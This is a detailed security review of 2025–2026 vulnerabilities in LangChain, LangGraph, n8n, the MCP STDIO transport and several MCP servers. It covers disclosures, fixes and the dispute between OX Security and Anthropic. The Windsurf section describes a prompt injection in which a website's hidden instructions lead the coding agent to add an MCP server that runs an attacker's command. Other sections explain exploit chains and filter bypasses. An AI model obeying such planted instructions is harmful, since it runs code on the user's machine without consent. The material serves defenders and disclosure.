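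Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:1610* (2026) labels the flaw "arbitrary code execution", which goes further than Cyata's findings. An attacker could make LangChain build a prompt template in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python. But the code runs only when the application later fills in the template, and Cyata found no way to run it through loading alone.

Porat reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and the maintainers released the fix on 23 December. `dumps()` now wraps any ordinary dictionary that contains `lc`, so that `load()` treats it as plain data. The maintainers also restricted `load()`, which by default now builds only objects on an approved list, ignores environment variables and refuses Jinja2 templates. These restrictions broke some existing programs, but unlike most of Langflow's early fixes, they also protect against attack routes that nobody has reported yet. The JavaScript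 edition of LangChain had the same flaw, which received its own number, CVE-2025-68665.

### Files and conversation history

Vladimir Tokarev of the data security company Cyera (not Cyata) reported two further flaws in December 2025. One is in `load_prompt()`, a LangChain function that loads prompt templates from files named in a configuration. The function opened any location the configuration gave. *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026) describes a hypothetical platform where users share templates. An attacker could publish a useful template whose list of examples points to the server's Docker login details, and LangChain would load those details as the examples.

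The function could open only `.txt`, `.json` and `.yaml` files, a weak limit because developers often keep cloud credentials in these formats. A stronger limit is that an attack works only if the application accepts prompt configurations from outsiders. In GitHub's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026), the maintainers call the functions undocumented and outdated. Tokarev calls them documented public functions, which would suggest that more programs use them.

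The other flaw is in LangGraph's checkpointer, which saves an agent's state after each step. An application can search these saved states by field, for example to find all conversations in which the user is Alice. With SQLite storage, LangGraph handled the value ("Alice") safely but inserted the field's name directly into the database query. If an application let users choose the field name, a user could retrieve everyone's conversations by entering part of a query as the name, an attack known as SQL injection.

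The maintainers say in their advisory, which Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-67644* reproduces, that an attacker gains little because people allowed to choose field names probably already have access to the database. They acknowledge that some applications rely on the filter to keep users' data separate, and in those applications the flaw exposes private conversations.

This flaw was more serious when combined with the way LangGraph rebuilt saved state. In *From SQLi to RCE*, Porat (2026), writing for Check Point Research, used the injected query to add a made-up row to the search results. LangGraph then rebuilt the saved state in that row, using code that could import any Python module and call any function in it, including the one that runs operating system commands. An attacker could therefore use a search box to execute code remotely.

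The second half of the chain, the unsafe rebuilding, is tracked separately as CVE-2026-28277. The SQL fix in December 2025 broke the chain, but the maintainers did not fix this second flaw until 5 March 2026. In the meantime, anyone who could write to the database by other means could still exploit it.

### How an n8n form gave access to the server's files

The n8n flaw of January 2026, CVE-2026-21858, needed neither a login nor a language model. n8n lets its users publish web forms that start a workflow, such as a job application with a CV attached. Attias (2026), in *Ni8mare*, who found the flaw at Cyera, traces it through the handling of uploaded files:

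1. A visitor submits the form. The request includes a `Content-Type` header, which identifies the format of the data.
2. For a normal upload, n8n saves the file under a random name in a temporary folder and records its location in a list of uploaded files.
3. For other formats, n8n copies the sender's fields into the part of memory that also contains this list.
4. The form code did not check the header. An attacker could change it and send a ready-made list, with the location of any file on the server.
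5. n8n copied the file from that location into the workflow as if the visitor had uploaded it.

n8n's chat feature checked the header before it touched any files. The form code lacked the same check.

The attacker can read the stolen file only if a workflow returns its contents. n8n described the vulnerable case as a public form that ends by returning a file. Attias demonstrated another case, in which a company's employees upload documents through a form and ask a chatbot about them. The attacker loads a server file into the chatbot's knowledge base and asks the chatbot what the file contains.

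### From reading files to using stored credentials

An attacker who can read two files can take over a typical self-hosted n8n installation. The database holds each user's ID, email address and hashed (scrambled) password, which n8n uses to build login cookies, and a configuration file holds the key it uses to sign them. Attias retrieved both files through the chatbot, computed the administrator's cookie and logged in without learning the password. An administrator can run code on the server through an ordinary n8n workflow step that runs operating system commands.

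In the demonstration, the command ran under an account without full control of the machine. That limits the damage an intruder can do to the machine, but the account still runs n8n, which is built to connect other systems. Attias lists cloud storage, customer databases, payment processors and the systems that build and release a company's software. A company may have one n8n server that stores the connections of thousands of employees. An intruder with administrator control can use those connections as n8n does, and the requests appear to the connected services to come from a trusted customer.

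Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) lists four other n8n flaws that let a logged-in user run code or read and write files on the server. An attacker can use the forged cookie to log in and exploit them. On 7 January, an independent researcher published an exploit that combined the form flaw with one of the four, CVE-2025-68613. Version 1.121.0 stops outsiders from getting in this way, but CVE-2026-21877, another of the four, affects versions up to 1.121.3, and the other two affect all versions before 2.0.0.

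### A fix seven weeks before the warning

Attias reported the form flaw on 9 November 2025, and n8n released a corrected version nine days later. n8n did not tell users why the update mattered until 7 January 2026. It said it wanted to give customers time to update and feared widespread attacks if it disclosed the flaw sooner.

Releasing the fix seven weeks before the security notice protected owners who install every update promptly, but those who wait for a notice had no reason to update sooner. There is no public record of an attack during that period. A working exploit was available the same day the details came out, putting anyone still running an old version at risk.

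In its first notice, n8n also wrongly limited the danger to forms with a file upload field. It then found that forms without one were vulnerable too, and corrected both the notice and the scanning tool it had given users. An owner who checked on the first day and found no upload fields could have wrongly concluded that the server was safe. According to n8n's formal advisory on GitHub (2026), the only stopgap was to restrict or switch off public forms and webhooks, the addresses at which n8n receives messages from other services.

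### Finding exposed servers and hidden libraries

n8n servers are easy to find from outside. Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw 26,512 hosts with versions older than 1.121.0 and published the search that finds them. Attias had estimated 100,000 affected servers. Neither figure shows how many servers could actually be attacked, because a version number does not reveal whether the owner has published a suitable form. Even so, such a search gives defenders and attackers a list to start from. The repair is also direct: the owner installs one update, and n8n updated the servers it hosts for customers itself.

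A vulnerable copy of LangChain does not show up in such a search because it sits inside another product, under that product's name, and the product's users may never have heard of LangChain. Red Hat issued a security update for OpenShift Lightspeed, an AI assistant for managing cloud software, on 30 January 2026, more than five weeks after LangChain's fix. IBM's *LangChain Serialization Injection Vulnerability in dumps()/dumpd()* covers its data platform watsonx.data. Another IBM bulletin reports two copies of the library, versions 0.3.29 and 0.3.80, in one component of Maximo, its software for managing equipment. The newer copy was one release short of the fix, so updating only one of them would have left the flaw in place.

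Customers of such products usually can't replace the library themselves without risking a breakdown, so they wait for the supplier's fix. With a component inventory, they can find out sooner that they need one. Suppliers that no longer need the library can remove it, as IBM did with LangChain to deal with the JavaScript flaw in its Rhapsody engineering software.

A product that contains the flawed version may not be open to attack because, as Kodem Security points out, a vulnerable package can be present in a program and never run. The developer could check whether the program uses any of the 12 vulnerable functions, but Cyata warns that a quick review is likely to miss some uses because LangChain calls the functions internally. For most teams, updating takes less work than proving that they don't need to.

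A team that installed version 0.3.81 in December 2025 was safe from the theft of secrets but still had the file-reading flaw, which the maintainers at first fixed only in the newer 1.2 series. They later added the fix to the 0.3 series, as CodSpeed's *fix(core): backport path-traversal fix to v0.3* records.

### Evidence of attacks

Attackers have exploited the n8n flaw. CIRCL's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026) collects reports from several monitoring services. Decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks attacks, first recorded attempts on 27 January 2026 and were still recording them on 20 July, when they logged 53 connections. A second service listed successful exploitation on 7 February, but neither service names a victim.

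CISA had not added CVE-2026-21858 to its KEV catalogue by 20 July. It did add CVE-2025-68613, the flaw that the January exploit used for its final step, according to heise online's *n8n*. An attacker who combines the two leaves evidence of both, so the listing of CVE-2025-68613 may reflect some attacks that also used CVE-2026-21858.

Neither the maintainers nor the finders report any attacks on LangChain or LangGraph. CISA adds an assessment of exploitation to new CVE records. Within days of publication, it rated the secrets flaw and the file flaw "proof of concept" and the LangGraph database flaw "none". CISA also rated the n8n flaw "none" on 8 January, less than three weeks before the first recorded attempt to exploit it.

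The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none occurred for a library like LangChain than for a server like n8n. Shadowserver can run a decoy n8n server and wait for attacks, since every n8n server accepts the same requests. A LangChain decoy would have to imitate a particular company's application, with a model and a reason for an attacker to write to it. In a real application, the theft of a key could look like an ordinary model response followed by an ordinary web request. The conditions for attacking LangChain are also harder to meet, so there may have been few attacks or none, but current monitoring would probably miss any that occurred.

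## The dispute over command execution in MCP's STDIO transport

The maintainers of Langflow, LangChain and n8n accepted that their software was at fault and released fixes. In April 2026 OX Security reported what it considered a flaw in MCP itself, and Anthropic replied that the software was working as intended. OX lists more than a dozen products with the same behaviour. Some of their developers released fixes, while others agreed with Anthropic.

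### How a configuration starts a program

An MCP client starts a STDIO server by reading a configuration that names a command, its arguments and the environment variables to set, and then running the command. Cantina, a security company, traces this through the official Python software development kit (SDK) for MCP, which takes the three values and starts a process with them.

The client runs the command and connects to the MCP server it starts. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that if the command does something else, the client returns an error, but only after the command has run. A command that deletes files would delete them, and the developer would see only a failed connection. OX found the same behaviour in the SDKs for other programming languages.

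A client can find out whether a program is an MCP server only by starting it and waiting for an answer, so a stricter check of the answer would come after the program had already started. Developers therefore have to control which programs the client may start, or who may choose them.

A laptop owner who writes their own MCP configuration could type the same command into a terminal, so MCP gives them no new power and there is little to control. But if a company's web application lets users add MCP servers through a form and passes their entries to the SDK, a stranger can choose a command that runs on the company's server, alongside its keys and databases. The stranger then has remote code execution, even though the SDK code is the same as on the laptop.

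### GPT Researcher

OX's investigation began with GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that searches the web and writes reports. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers were looking for ways to attack AI software when they found that GPT Researcher let users set up their own STDIO server. Any operating system command they entered ran on the machine. VulDB's *Submit #785858*, an entry in a vulnerability database, gives the path through the code:

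1. A user's browser and GPT Researcher exchange messages over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open. GPT Researcher does not ask for a login.
2. A message can include MCP configurations, each with a command, arguments and environment variables.
3. GPT Researcher passes these values, unchecked, to a function that starts a process.

Anyone who can reach the WebSocket can therefore run commands. Running GPT Researcher only on one's own computer does not prevent this. According to *Vulnerability Summary*, a copy of the public bug report, GPT Researcher does not check the `Origin` header, so any web page the owner visits can send the message. OX demonstrated this with a page that gave the attacker remote control of a computer running GPT Researcher locally.

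The flaw has two CVE numbers. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-65720* (2026) covers the attack through a web page, with a CVSS score of 9.8. That number was reserved in November 2025, but the record did not appear until 15 July 2026, three months after OX's announcement. *Unauthenticated RCE in gpt-researcher via MCP Command Injection* links the direct attack to CVE-2026-5631, with a score of 7.3. A reader who finds only the second record could underestimate the flaw's severity. OX lists version 3.4.4, the latest at the time, as vulnerable, and OpenCVE listed no fix in August.

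### Bisheng and open registration

Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications, requires users to log in before adding an MCP server, but anyone can register. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes an attacker who creates an account and adds an MCP server with a `stdio` configuration that contains a command. Bisheng's MCP manager passes the command to the SDK without checking it against a list of approved programs, and the command runs with the permissions of the Bisheng server.

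A login check confirms that a caller has an account. It limits who can attack only if someone decides who gets an account, for example an administrator who creates one for each employee. With open registration, an attacker can create an account and pass the check in a minute or two. The flaw still counts as "authenticated", which usually makes administrators treat it as less urgent.

Bisheng's owners have little information about its flaw, CVE-2026-33224. OX's summary lists the flaw as patched, but OX's advisory lists all versions as affected and notes that the entry will be updated. Neither gives a fixed version. In June 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026) had no severity score for the flaw, and the description in Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) comes from press coverage.

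Fixing the MCP form alone would not have stopped users from running code on Bisheng. VulnCheck's *BISHENG Authenticated Arbitrary Python Code Execution via Workflow run_once* describes another endpoint, in versions before 2.6.0, where any logged-in user could submit Python code. Bisheng ran the code with `exec()` and no sandbox, much as Langflow did. Turning off open registration makes both flaws harder to reach.

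LangBot, a chatbot platform, has the same combination. In version 4.10.7 and earlier, anyone who can sign up can start a process on the server, according to a record that Intruder reproduces. The record lists no fixed version.

### LiteLLM and its two CVE records

LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards a company's requests to model providers, so it usually holds the company's keys for those providers. Users could add an MCP server by submitting a configuration, and LiteLLM ran the command in it. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), stress in *Security Update* that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* notes that an ordinary internal user's key was enough. In a company that gives every developer such a key, any developer or anyone who stole a developer's key could take over the gateway.

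The easiest route was through two endpoints for testing an MCP server before saving it. To test a STDIO server, LiteLLM had to start it, so the attacker's command ran without leaving a saved configuration. Version 1.83.7 restricts these endpoints to administrators. It also accepts only seven commands, including `python`, `npx` and `docker`, and checks the command again just before running it, in case an older configuration is still in the database.

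Attackers exploited this flaw, but only one of its two CVE records shows it. That record, CVE-2026-42271, covers the test endpoints. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) dates it to 8 May. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in June, citing active exploitation. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271 (GCVE-0-2026-42271)* (2026) gives 8 June as the date it was added and 22 June as the deadline for repairs.

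CVE-2026-30623, the number in OX's report, covers the creation of MCP servers, and LiteLLM's founders say it also covers the test endpoints. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026) did not appear until 15 July. The next day, five weeks after adding the other CVE to KEV, CISA rated this one's exploitation "none". CISA also scored it 9.8, assuming that an attacker needs no account, which contradicts LiteLLM's explanation. The description names only version 1.18.10. An administrator who looked up the number from OX's report would find no known attacks and might not recognise their own version as vulnerable. Installing 1.83.7 fixes both vulnerabilities.

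### How attackers got past Flowise's approved commands

The developers of Flowise, an editor for AI workflows similar to Langflow, knew that STDIO configurations were risky before OX contacted them. They had added a feature for custom MCP servers in March 2025 and later restricted it to the commands `node`, `npx`, `python`, `python3` and `docker`. Flowise also rejected dangerous file paths, characters that join commands, and changes to certain environment variables.

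The approved commands are launchers, which run other programs. OX used an `npx` option that takes another command as its argument. Flowise found the name `npx` on the approved list and started the launcher, which ran OX's command.

Researchers at Obsidian Security, which had earlier found Langflow's browser-request flaw (CVE-2025-34291), used the launcher to download and run a package without any unusual option. Many people normally install an MCP server this way, so an attacker only has to publish a package first. A filter that checks the command can't distinguish a harmful package from a useful one, because both requests have the same form.

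CVE-2026-40933 covers both reports. Flowise blocked the options involved, but Obsidian then bypassed the block by setting an environment variable, which worked on version 3.1.2. Obsidian did not report this bypass because it thought further filters would lead to endless repairs. It had asked Flowise to turn STDIO servers off by default, but Flowise preferred to "limit what we know is bad" and keep a feature that users might rely on.

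An attacker doesn't need a Flowise account if they can persuade someone who has one to import a malicious workflow. Flowise users share workflows as exported files, which can contain an MCP configuration. When Flowise displays an imported workflow, it has to start the MCP server to list the server's tools in a menu. This runs the attacker's command before the user has saved or run anything.

Flowise's hosted service is not vulnerable because it disables STDIO servers. People who run Flowise themselves can disable them with one setting.

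Tencent's WeKnora went through a similar sequence. Averlon's *GHSA-78h3-63c4-5fqc* describes the original flaw, in which a logged-in user could save a command that WeKnora ran when testing the server. Version 2.0.5 added a filter, but it missed an option that makes a launcher run code directly. The developers chose the stronger remedy of disabling STDIO servers entirely in version 2.0.10, according to Miggo's *CVE-2026-30861*, which criticises them for not telling users why the update mattered.

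LiteLLM's list contains the same kinds of launcher as Flowise's. Its restriction to administrators therefore probably does more for security than the list does.

### Windsurf and changes to a configuration file

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, runs on the developer's own computer and keeps its MCP configuration in a file that the agent can edit. In OX's attack, the developer visits a malicious website and copies a prompt that looks harmless. When Windsurf fetches the site while working on the prompt, the site sends it different content, with hidden instructions to add an MCP server. Windsurf edits the file without first showing the developer the change, then starts the new server, which runs the attacker's command.

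OX calls this a zero-click attack. The developer does have to copy the prompt into Windsurf, but is never asked to approve the new server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) lists version 1.9544.26 and gives a score of 8.0. In April, OX listed the flaw as reported to the developers, and Obsidian writes that Windsurf acknowledged and fixed it.

OX found that the agent could also edit the configuration in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these products ask the user to approve the change first. Their vendors do not consider this a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve a change without understanding it. Obsidian is closer to the vendors' view. It argues that a developer who marks a project as trusted in Claude Code already allows files in it to run commands, and few people call that a flaw. Approval is still weak protection if the request doesn't show the command,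 because the user can't tell that agreeing to edit a settings file means agreeing to run a program.

### Hidden options and mistaken CVE numbers

The web interfaces of DocsGPT and Letta, two platforms for AI agents and assistants, offered only network connections to MCP servers, but their backends still accepted STDIO. OX captured the request that its own browser sent, changed the connection type and added a command. It ran commands on Letta's production servers this way. In its summary, OX calls the DocsGPT attack "MITM" (man-in-the-middle), which usually means intercepting someone else's traffic. Here the attacker alters only their own request, so encryption between the browser and the server does not prevent the attack. Both companies have fixed their hosted services.

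OX's summary table also lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz. The longer advisory lists Jaaz as CVE-2026-30616, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) confirms that number. The table below uses the corrected number. "Reported" there means OX told the developers and listed no fix.

| CVE record | Product | Who could supply the command | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65720 | GPT Researcher | Anyone who can reach it, or a web page its user opens | No fix listed |
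| CVE-2026-33224 | Bisheng | Anyone who registers | Patched, version not given |
| CVE-2026-30623 and CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM | Anyone with a LiteLLM key | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-40933 | Flowise | A user who can edit workflows, or the author of an imported one | Filters added, 3.1.2 still vulnerable |
| CVE-2026-30615 | Windsurf | The author of a web page that Windsurf reads | Fixed, according to Obsidian |
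| CVE-2026-26015 | DocsGPT | A user who alters a request | Hosted service patched |
| CVE-2026-30616 | Jaaz | Anyone who can reach it | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30617 | Langchain-Chatchat | Anyone who can reach it | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30618 | Fay | Anyone who can reach its web page | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30624 | Agent Zero | Anyone who can reach its web page | Reported |
| CVE-2026-30625 | Upsonic | A user who can create MCP tasks | Warning added in 0.72.0 |
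| CVE-2026-54449 | LangBot | Anyone with an account | No fix listed |

Langflow has the same weakness when automatic login is on, but OX's advisory listed no CVE number for it. OX reported the weakness on 11 January 2026 and received a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

### What the large figures count

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but gives no method for any of these figures.

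The first figure covers downloads of the MCP SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. As with LangChain, the number of programs that use the SDKs is much smaller than the number of downloads. Many of those programs never run a command chosen by a stranger. Some use the SDK only to build an MCP server, and others connect only over HTTP.

The 7,000 servers are reachable from the internet, which many of these attacks require, but an attack also requires the server to accept STDIO configurations from untrusted users. Smimite, who audited a security product's MCP server after reading OX's report, points out that the advisory concerns how MCP clients start processes. A typical MCP server only answers requests for its tools and can be exposed to the internet without having this flaw.

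OX Security uses the figure of 200,000 as a maximum in its announcement ("up to" 200,000 instances) but as a minimum in a summary sheet, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* (more than 200,000 exposed servers). The sheet also lists 150 million downloads in its title but 50 million in its text.

OX's tests are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and their reports led to at least ten CVE records. They also found 915 Langflow servers on a search engine for internet-connected machines, but didn't test how many were vulnerable to the attack. OX sells a product that detects this pattern in code, so it benefits from a large estimate, but the test results don't depend on it.

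### Whether the SDKs should restrict commands

OX argues that when so many developers make the same mistake, the shared code should prevent it. The SDK doesn't warn that a command field is dangerous, and many people who build on it are not security specialists. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, bdtechtalks similarly argues that if tens of thousands of developers each have to write their own protection, some will get it wrong.

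By OX's account, Anthropic confirmed that the behaviour was intended and declined to change the protocol. Anthropic considered the way STDIO starts programs a secure default and held developers responsible for filtering input. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes similar responses from LangChain and from FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building MCP software. LangChain leaves the checking of untrusted input to "the application author", and FastMCP's response is that the specification requires starting a process. Defenders of the design also value its flexibility, since MCP is meant for every kind of tool and its designers can't predict which programs people will need.

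One of OX's proposals is for the SDK to require developers to define the permitted servers in advance, so that users only choose from a list. This would stop a stranger from choosing which program runs, but it would also prevent users from adding their own servers, which is the point of the feature in Flowise and Bisheng. A second proposal would require developers to turn on a setting with an alarming name before the SDK accepts arbitrary commands. Developers of products built around custom servers would turn it on, but they would at least have to notice the danger, and reviewers could search for the setting.

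OX also suggests adding a list of approved commands to the SDK, and says this one change would protect every product. Its own attack on Flowise is evidence against that claim. A useful list would have to include the common launchers, and an attacker can use a launcher to run almost anything. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* lists sandboxing among the proposals, which would limit the damage any command could do. However, many local servers are meant to work with the user's files and programs, so a strict sandbox would break them unless the user granted exceptions.

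Any fix in the SDK would also be limited because the SDK receives a command as text, without information about who wrote it. The web application can check whether the request came from an administrator or a newly registered user, so it is the better place to decide whether to allow the command.

### Changes to MCP's security guidance

After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security policy to recommend using STDIO adapters "with caution". By July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* was more specific, stating that a STDIO server and its client may run with equal privileges and that the SDK does not protect either from the other. On this view, a malicious server can run any code as soon as someone starts it. The policy adds that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who needs isolation must provide it.

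As of August, the MCP project's security guidance required clients that let users add a local server with one click to show the exact command in full, identify it as dangerous and get the user's explicit approval. The project also recommends running servers in a sandbox with few privileges, and maintains that the STDIO transport "is not inherently vulnerable".

These rules would have stopped the Windsurf attack if the developer had read the command and refused it. They don't protect Bisheng, where the attacker would be the one approving a command that runs on somebody else's machine. The guidance for services that start STDIO servers on behalf of a separate client fits Bisheng better. It recommends sandboxing and extra authorization for dangerous commands, but doesn't require them.

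The July revision of the protocol kept the launch step. The changes that followed OX's report give developers clearer warnings, but a product that passes untrusted configuration to the SDK remains vulnerable until its own developers change it.

### Who controls the configuration

Obsidian proposes a rule that accounts for most of these cases. Starting a STDIO server is a vulnerability when a less trusted person, or a file from an untrusted source, can influence which program a more trusted system starts, and no authorization check, isolation or explicit approval stands in between.

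By this rule, there is no vulnerability when a developer configures a server on their own laptop, and Anthropic is right that the SDK does what it should. Bisheng and the old version of LiteLLM were vulnerable because they let people with ordinary accounts choose which programs a shared server ran. The fix belongs in those products, as LiteLLM showed by restricting that choice to administrators. OX's evidence supports a more modest criticism of MCP, that its SDKs made a dangerous mistake easy and gave no warning, and that a safer default would probably have prevented some of these flaws.

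Obsidian reports that the maintainers of GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Langchain-Chatchat and Jaaz regard this command execution as normal for a tool that one person runs locally. That defence holds only if nobody but the owner can write the configuration. In GPT Researcher, any web page the owner visits can also write it, so the program is flawed even by its maintainers' standard.

The same reasoning applies to files. The software runs a command it finds in an imported Flowise workflow or an edited Windsurf settings file, even though the file looks like data. Anyone allowed to change such a file can run programs on the machine, so a team should review changes to it as carefully as changes to source code.

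## MCP servers that control databases, web servers and internal networks

An attacker who can choose which program an MCP client starts gets a foothold on someone else's machine, but still has to find something worth taking. Some MCP servers already control valuable assets, such as a company's database, the web server in front of its sites, or services on its private network. A flaw in one of these servers can do serious damage without any code execution, because the attacker can call the server's existing tools, and the server carries out the calls with its own credentials.

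| CVE record | MCP server | Flaw | CVSS score | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66335 | Apache Doris | SQL injection through the database name | 5.3 | 0.6.1 |
| CVE-2025-66336 | Apache Doris | Metadata query ignores the caller's rights | 8.1 | 0.6.1 |
| CVE-2026-49257 | Apache Pinot, by StarTree | No login by default | 10.0 | 3.1.0 |
| CVE-2026-9680 | Alibaba RDS | Open to the network by default | 5.8 | None named |
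| CVE-2026-33032 | nginx-ui | Tool endpoint lacks the login check | 9.8 | 2.3.4 or 2.3.6, accounts differ |
| CVE-2026-14540 | Google MCP Toolbox | Server-side request forgery through redirects | 8.0 | Later than 1.4.0 |

### Akamai's review of official servers

The first four flaws in the table concern servers that the cloud and security company Akamai examined in a review of about 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers looked at how each server authenticates callers, how it decides what a caller may do, what its tools can do, and how it sends commands to the database or cloud service behind it. MCP leaves these decisions to each developer, so they vary widely.

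The researchers built an automated, AI-supported tool to replicate many servers and search them for flaws. Akamai names vulnerabilities in the MCP servers for the databases Apache Doris and Apache Pinot, and in one for Alibaba's database management service, RDS. It calls these vulnerabilities representative of a broader problem.

The review is weak evidence of how widespread the problem is. Akamai does not report how many servers its tool flagged, how often the tool was wrong or what kinds of flaw it could miss. Three in 300 is therefore a count of published cases, and the share of official servers with a serious flaw could be much higher. The details of the three cases are more useful, because the developers had made quite different efforts at security.

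### An unchecked database name in Apache Doris

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data quickly, often behind dashboards and reports. Its MCP server lets an agent look up tables and run queries in SQL, the language that most databases use. The developers had built a security manager with several layers. Akamai describes how a request passed through it:

1. A client connects, and the server verifies its JSON Web Token, a signed piece of text that identifies the user.
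2. The server creates a security context for the user. This contains one of four clearance levels, from public to secret, and the rules for checking queries.
3. The client calls the query tool. The function behind it takes five arguments: the query, a database name, a catalogue name, a maximum number of rows and a time limit.
4. A validator checks the query against the rules, but it examines only the first part and ignores the rest.
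5. The server puts the database name in front of the query and sends the combined text to Doris. No step has checked the name.

The name should be a single word, such as `sales`. An attacker can instead send a longer text containing a complete SQL statement, which Doris runs along with the query. The login check and the assignment of a clearance level work as intended, but the validator and the database process different texts. A validator can protect the database only if it examines the final text, after the server has added everything else.

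LangGraph's developers made a similar mistake with the names of search fields. Names cause trouble because a program usually has to insert the names of databases, tables and fields into the query itself, whereas it can normally send values separately so that the database never treats them as instructions. The developer therefore has to remember to check names against a list of permitted ones.

To exploit this flaw, an attacker needs access to a client that is connected to the Doris server, which may be why the official ratings are mild. In the Apache project's notice, *CVE-2025-66335*, Chen (2026) rates the flaw "moderate", and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) scores it 5.3. Akamai gives a more alarming description, in which an attacker with such a client can run any command on the database.

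Apache later announced a second flaw of the same kind. Kirs's *CVE-2025-66336* (2026) reports that the server also inserted the caller's database name directly into a query for metadata, which describes how the data is organised, and ran the query without passing on the caller's authorization. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66336* (2026) explains that a logged-in user could see metadata from databases outside their permitted scope, as could an anonymous caller if the operator had disabled login. It lists a score of 8.1, well above the first flaw's, although reading metadata sounds less harmful than running arbitrary SQL.

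Version 0.6.1 fixes both flaws, so the order of their scores makes no practical difference here. The delay in disclosure matters more. Akamai reported the first flaw on 27 November 2025 and Apache issued a patch on 30 December, but the first public notice came only in April 2026 and the second in June. As with n8n, owners who waited for a notice stayed vulnerable after the fix was available, in this case for more than three months.

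### Pinot's missing login

Apache Pinot is a database for fast queries on data that changes constantly, such as user activity. StarTree, which sells services based on Pinot, develops the Pinot MCP server. By default, this server did not authenticate callers, unlike the Doris server, which had a layered security manager, though one with a gap.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, traces this to the default settings. OAuth, a standard way to log in, was off, so the server registered all its tools without authentication. It also listened on every network interface, so it accepted connections from other computers. Anyone who could reach the machine could therefore use a server set up according to the project's own instructions for the HTTP transport.

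The MCP server authenticates to Pinot with a token or password that the operator supplies through environment variables. According to the advisory, this credential typically belongs to a privileged service account. When a stranger calls the query tool, the MCP server forwards the query with that credential, and Pinot accepts it and returns the data. The stranger has no Pinot account and never sees the credential, but can use its rights for as long as the MCP server answers.

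According to Akamai, the server checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data, so it accepted such queries for any table. Akamai concludes that an attacker could take over the database completely. Read queries alone offer little support for that conclusion. The stronger evidence in the advisory is that other tools on the same server could create and change schemas (definitions of what a table contains) and table settings. Those changes succeed only if the server's account has permission to make them.

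These facts explain the score of 10.0, the highest possible. An attacker needs only network access and a single tool call, with no account or user action. CVSS also raises the score when a flaw in one system lets an attacker harm another, and here the MCP server acts on the separate Pinot cluster. The score is based on the default settings and a powerful account. The same code would have scored lower if an operator had limited the server to connections from its own machine.

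Akamai contacted StarTree on 30 September 2025, and two weeks later StarTree added OAuth as an option, so Akamai lists versions up to 1.1.0 as affected. But OAuth was off by default, and OSV lists every version up to 3.0.1 as affected. An administrator who read Akamai's list and installed version 2 or 3 could have thought the problem was solved while the server still accepted calls from anyone.

On 23 May 2026, ten days after The Register covered Akamai's findings, an independent researcher reported the default settings to the project. StarTree released the final fix, version 3.1.0, two days later, nearly eight months after Akamai's first message. By default, this version listens only on its own machine, and it requires OAuth for outside connections. It also analyses the whole query to confirm that it is a single read-only statement.

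### The confused deputy problem

The Pinot advisory describes its flaw as a confused deputy, the term that the six cyber agencies used for the procurement agent in their scenario. A confused deputy uses its own access rights to fulfil a request without checking whether the requester is entitled to the result. Stronger security on the target system would not help, because the deputy already has access to it.

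An MCP server carries out requests with its own privileges, even if the caller has fewer or none. The database behind the server can't detect that a caller lacks permission, because the server is authorized to use the database and connects with a valid password. The database logs record the MCP server's account, so an investigator may not be able to tell who requested the data.

Developers can address this by having the MCP server check, on every tool call, whether the caller may perform the requested action. Alternatively, the server can pass the caller's identity to the database, which then applies that person's own permissions. Passing on the identity is usually safer, because a forgotten check in one tool then gives a caller nothing beyond their existing rights. It is also more work, since every caller needs a database account and the two systems must match callers to accounts in the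 same way. A single service account is easier to set up, which probably explains why it is so common.

A login requirement identifies the caller, but the server still has to use that information. In the second Doris flaw, a user could log in properly, but the server would then run the metadata query without the user's authorization attached. Giving the server's own account fewer database permissions limits the damage from such mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

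Developers will probably have to make these choices themselves. Meiri, who leads an AI security research group at Akamai, writes that the July 2026 revision of MCP leaves them entirely responsible for building critical security boundaries.

### Alibaba's server and a much lower score

The Alibaba RDS server had almost the same flaw as Pinot's but exposed much less. Alibaba RDS sets up and runs databases for its customers. According to Akamai, one component of its MCP server listens on every network interface and requires no login. The component's only tool takes a question in ordinary language and returns the most relevant descriptions of database tables. An agent uses these to work out which tables it needs.

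A stranger who calls the tool gets table names and structures, and possibly other sensitive metadata, but not the rows in the tables. The metadata is still useful to an attacker who later finds a way to run queries, because they will already know which table holds customer records and what its columns are called.

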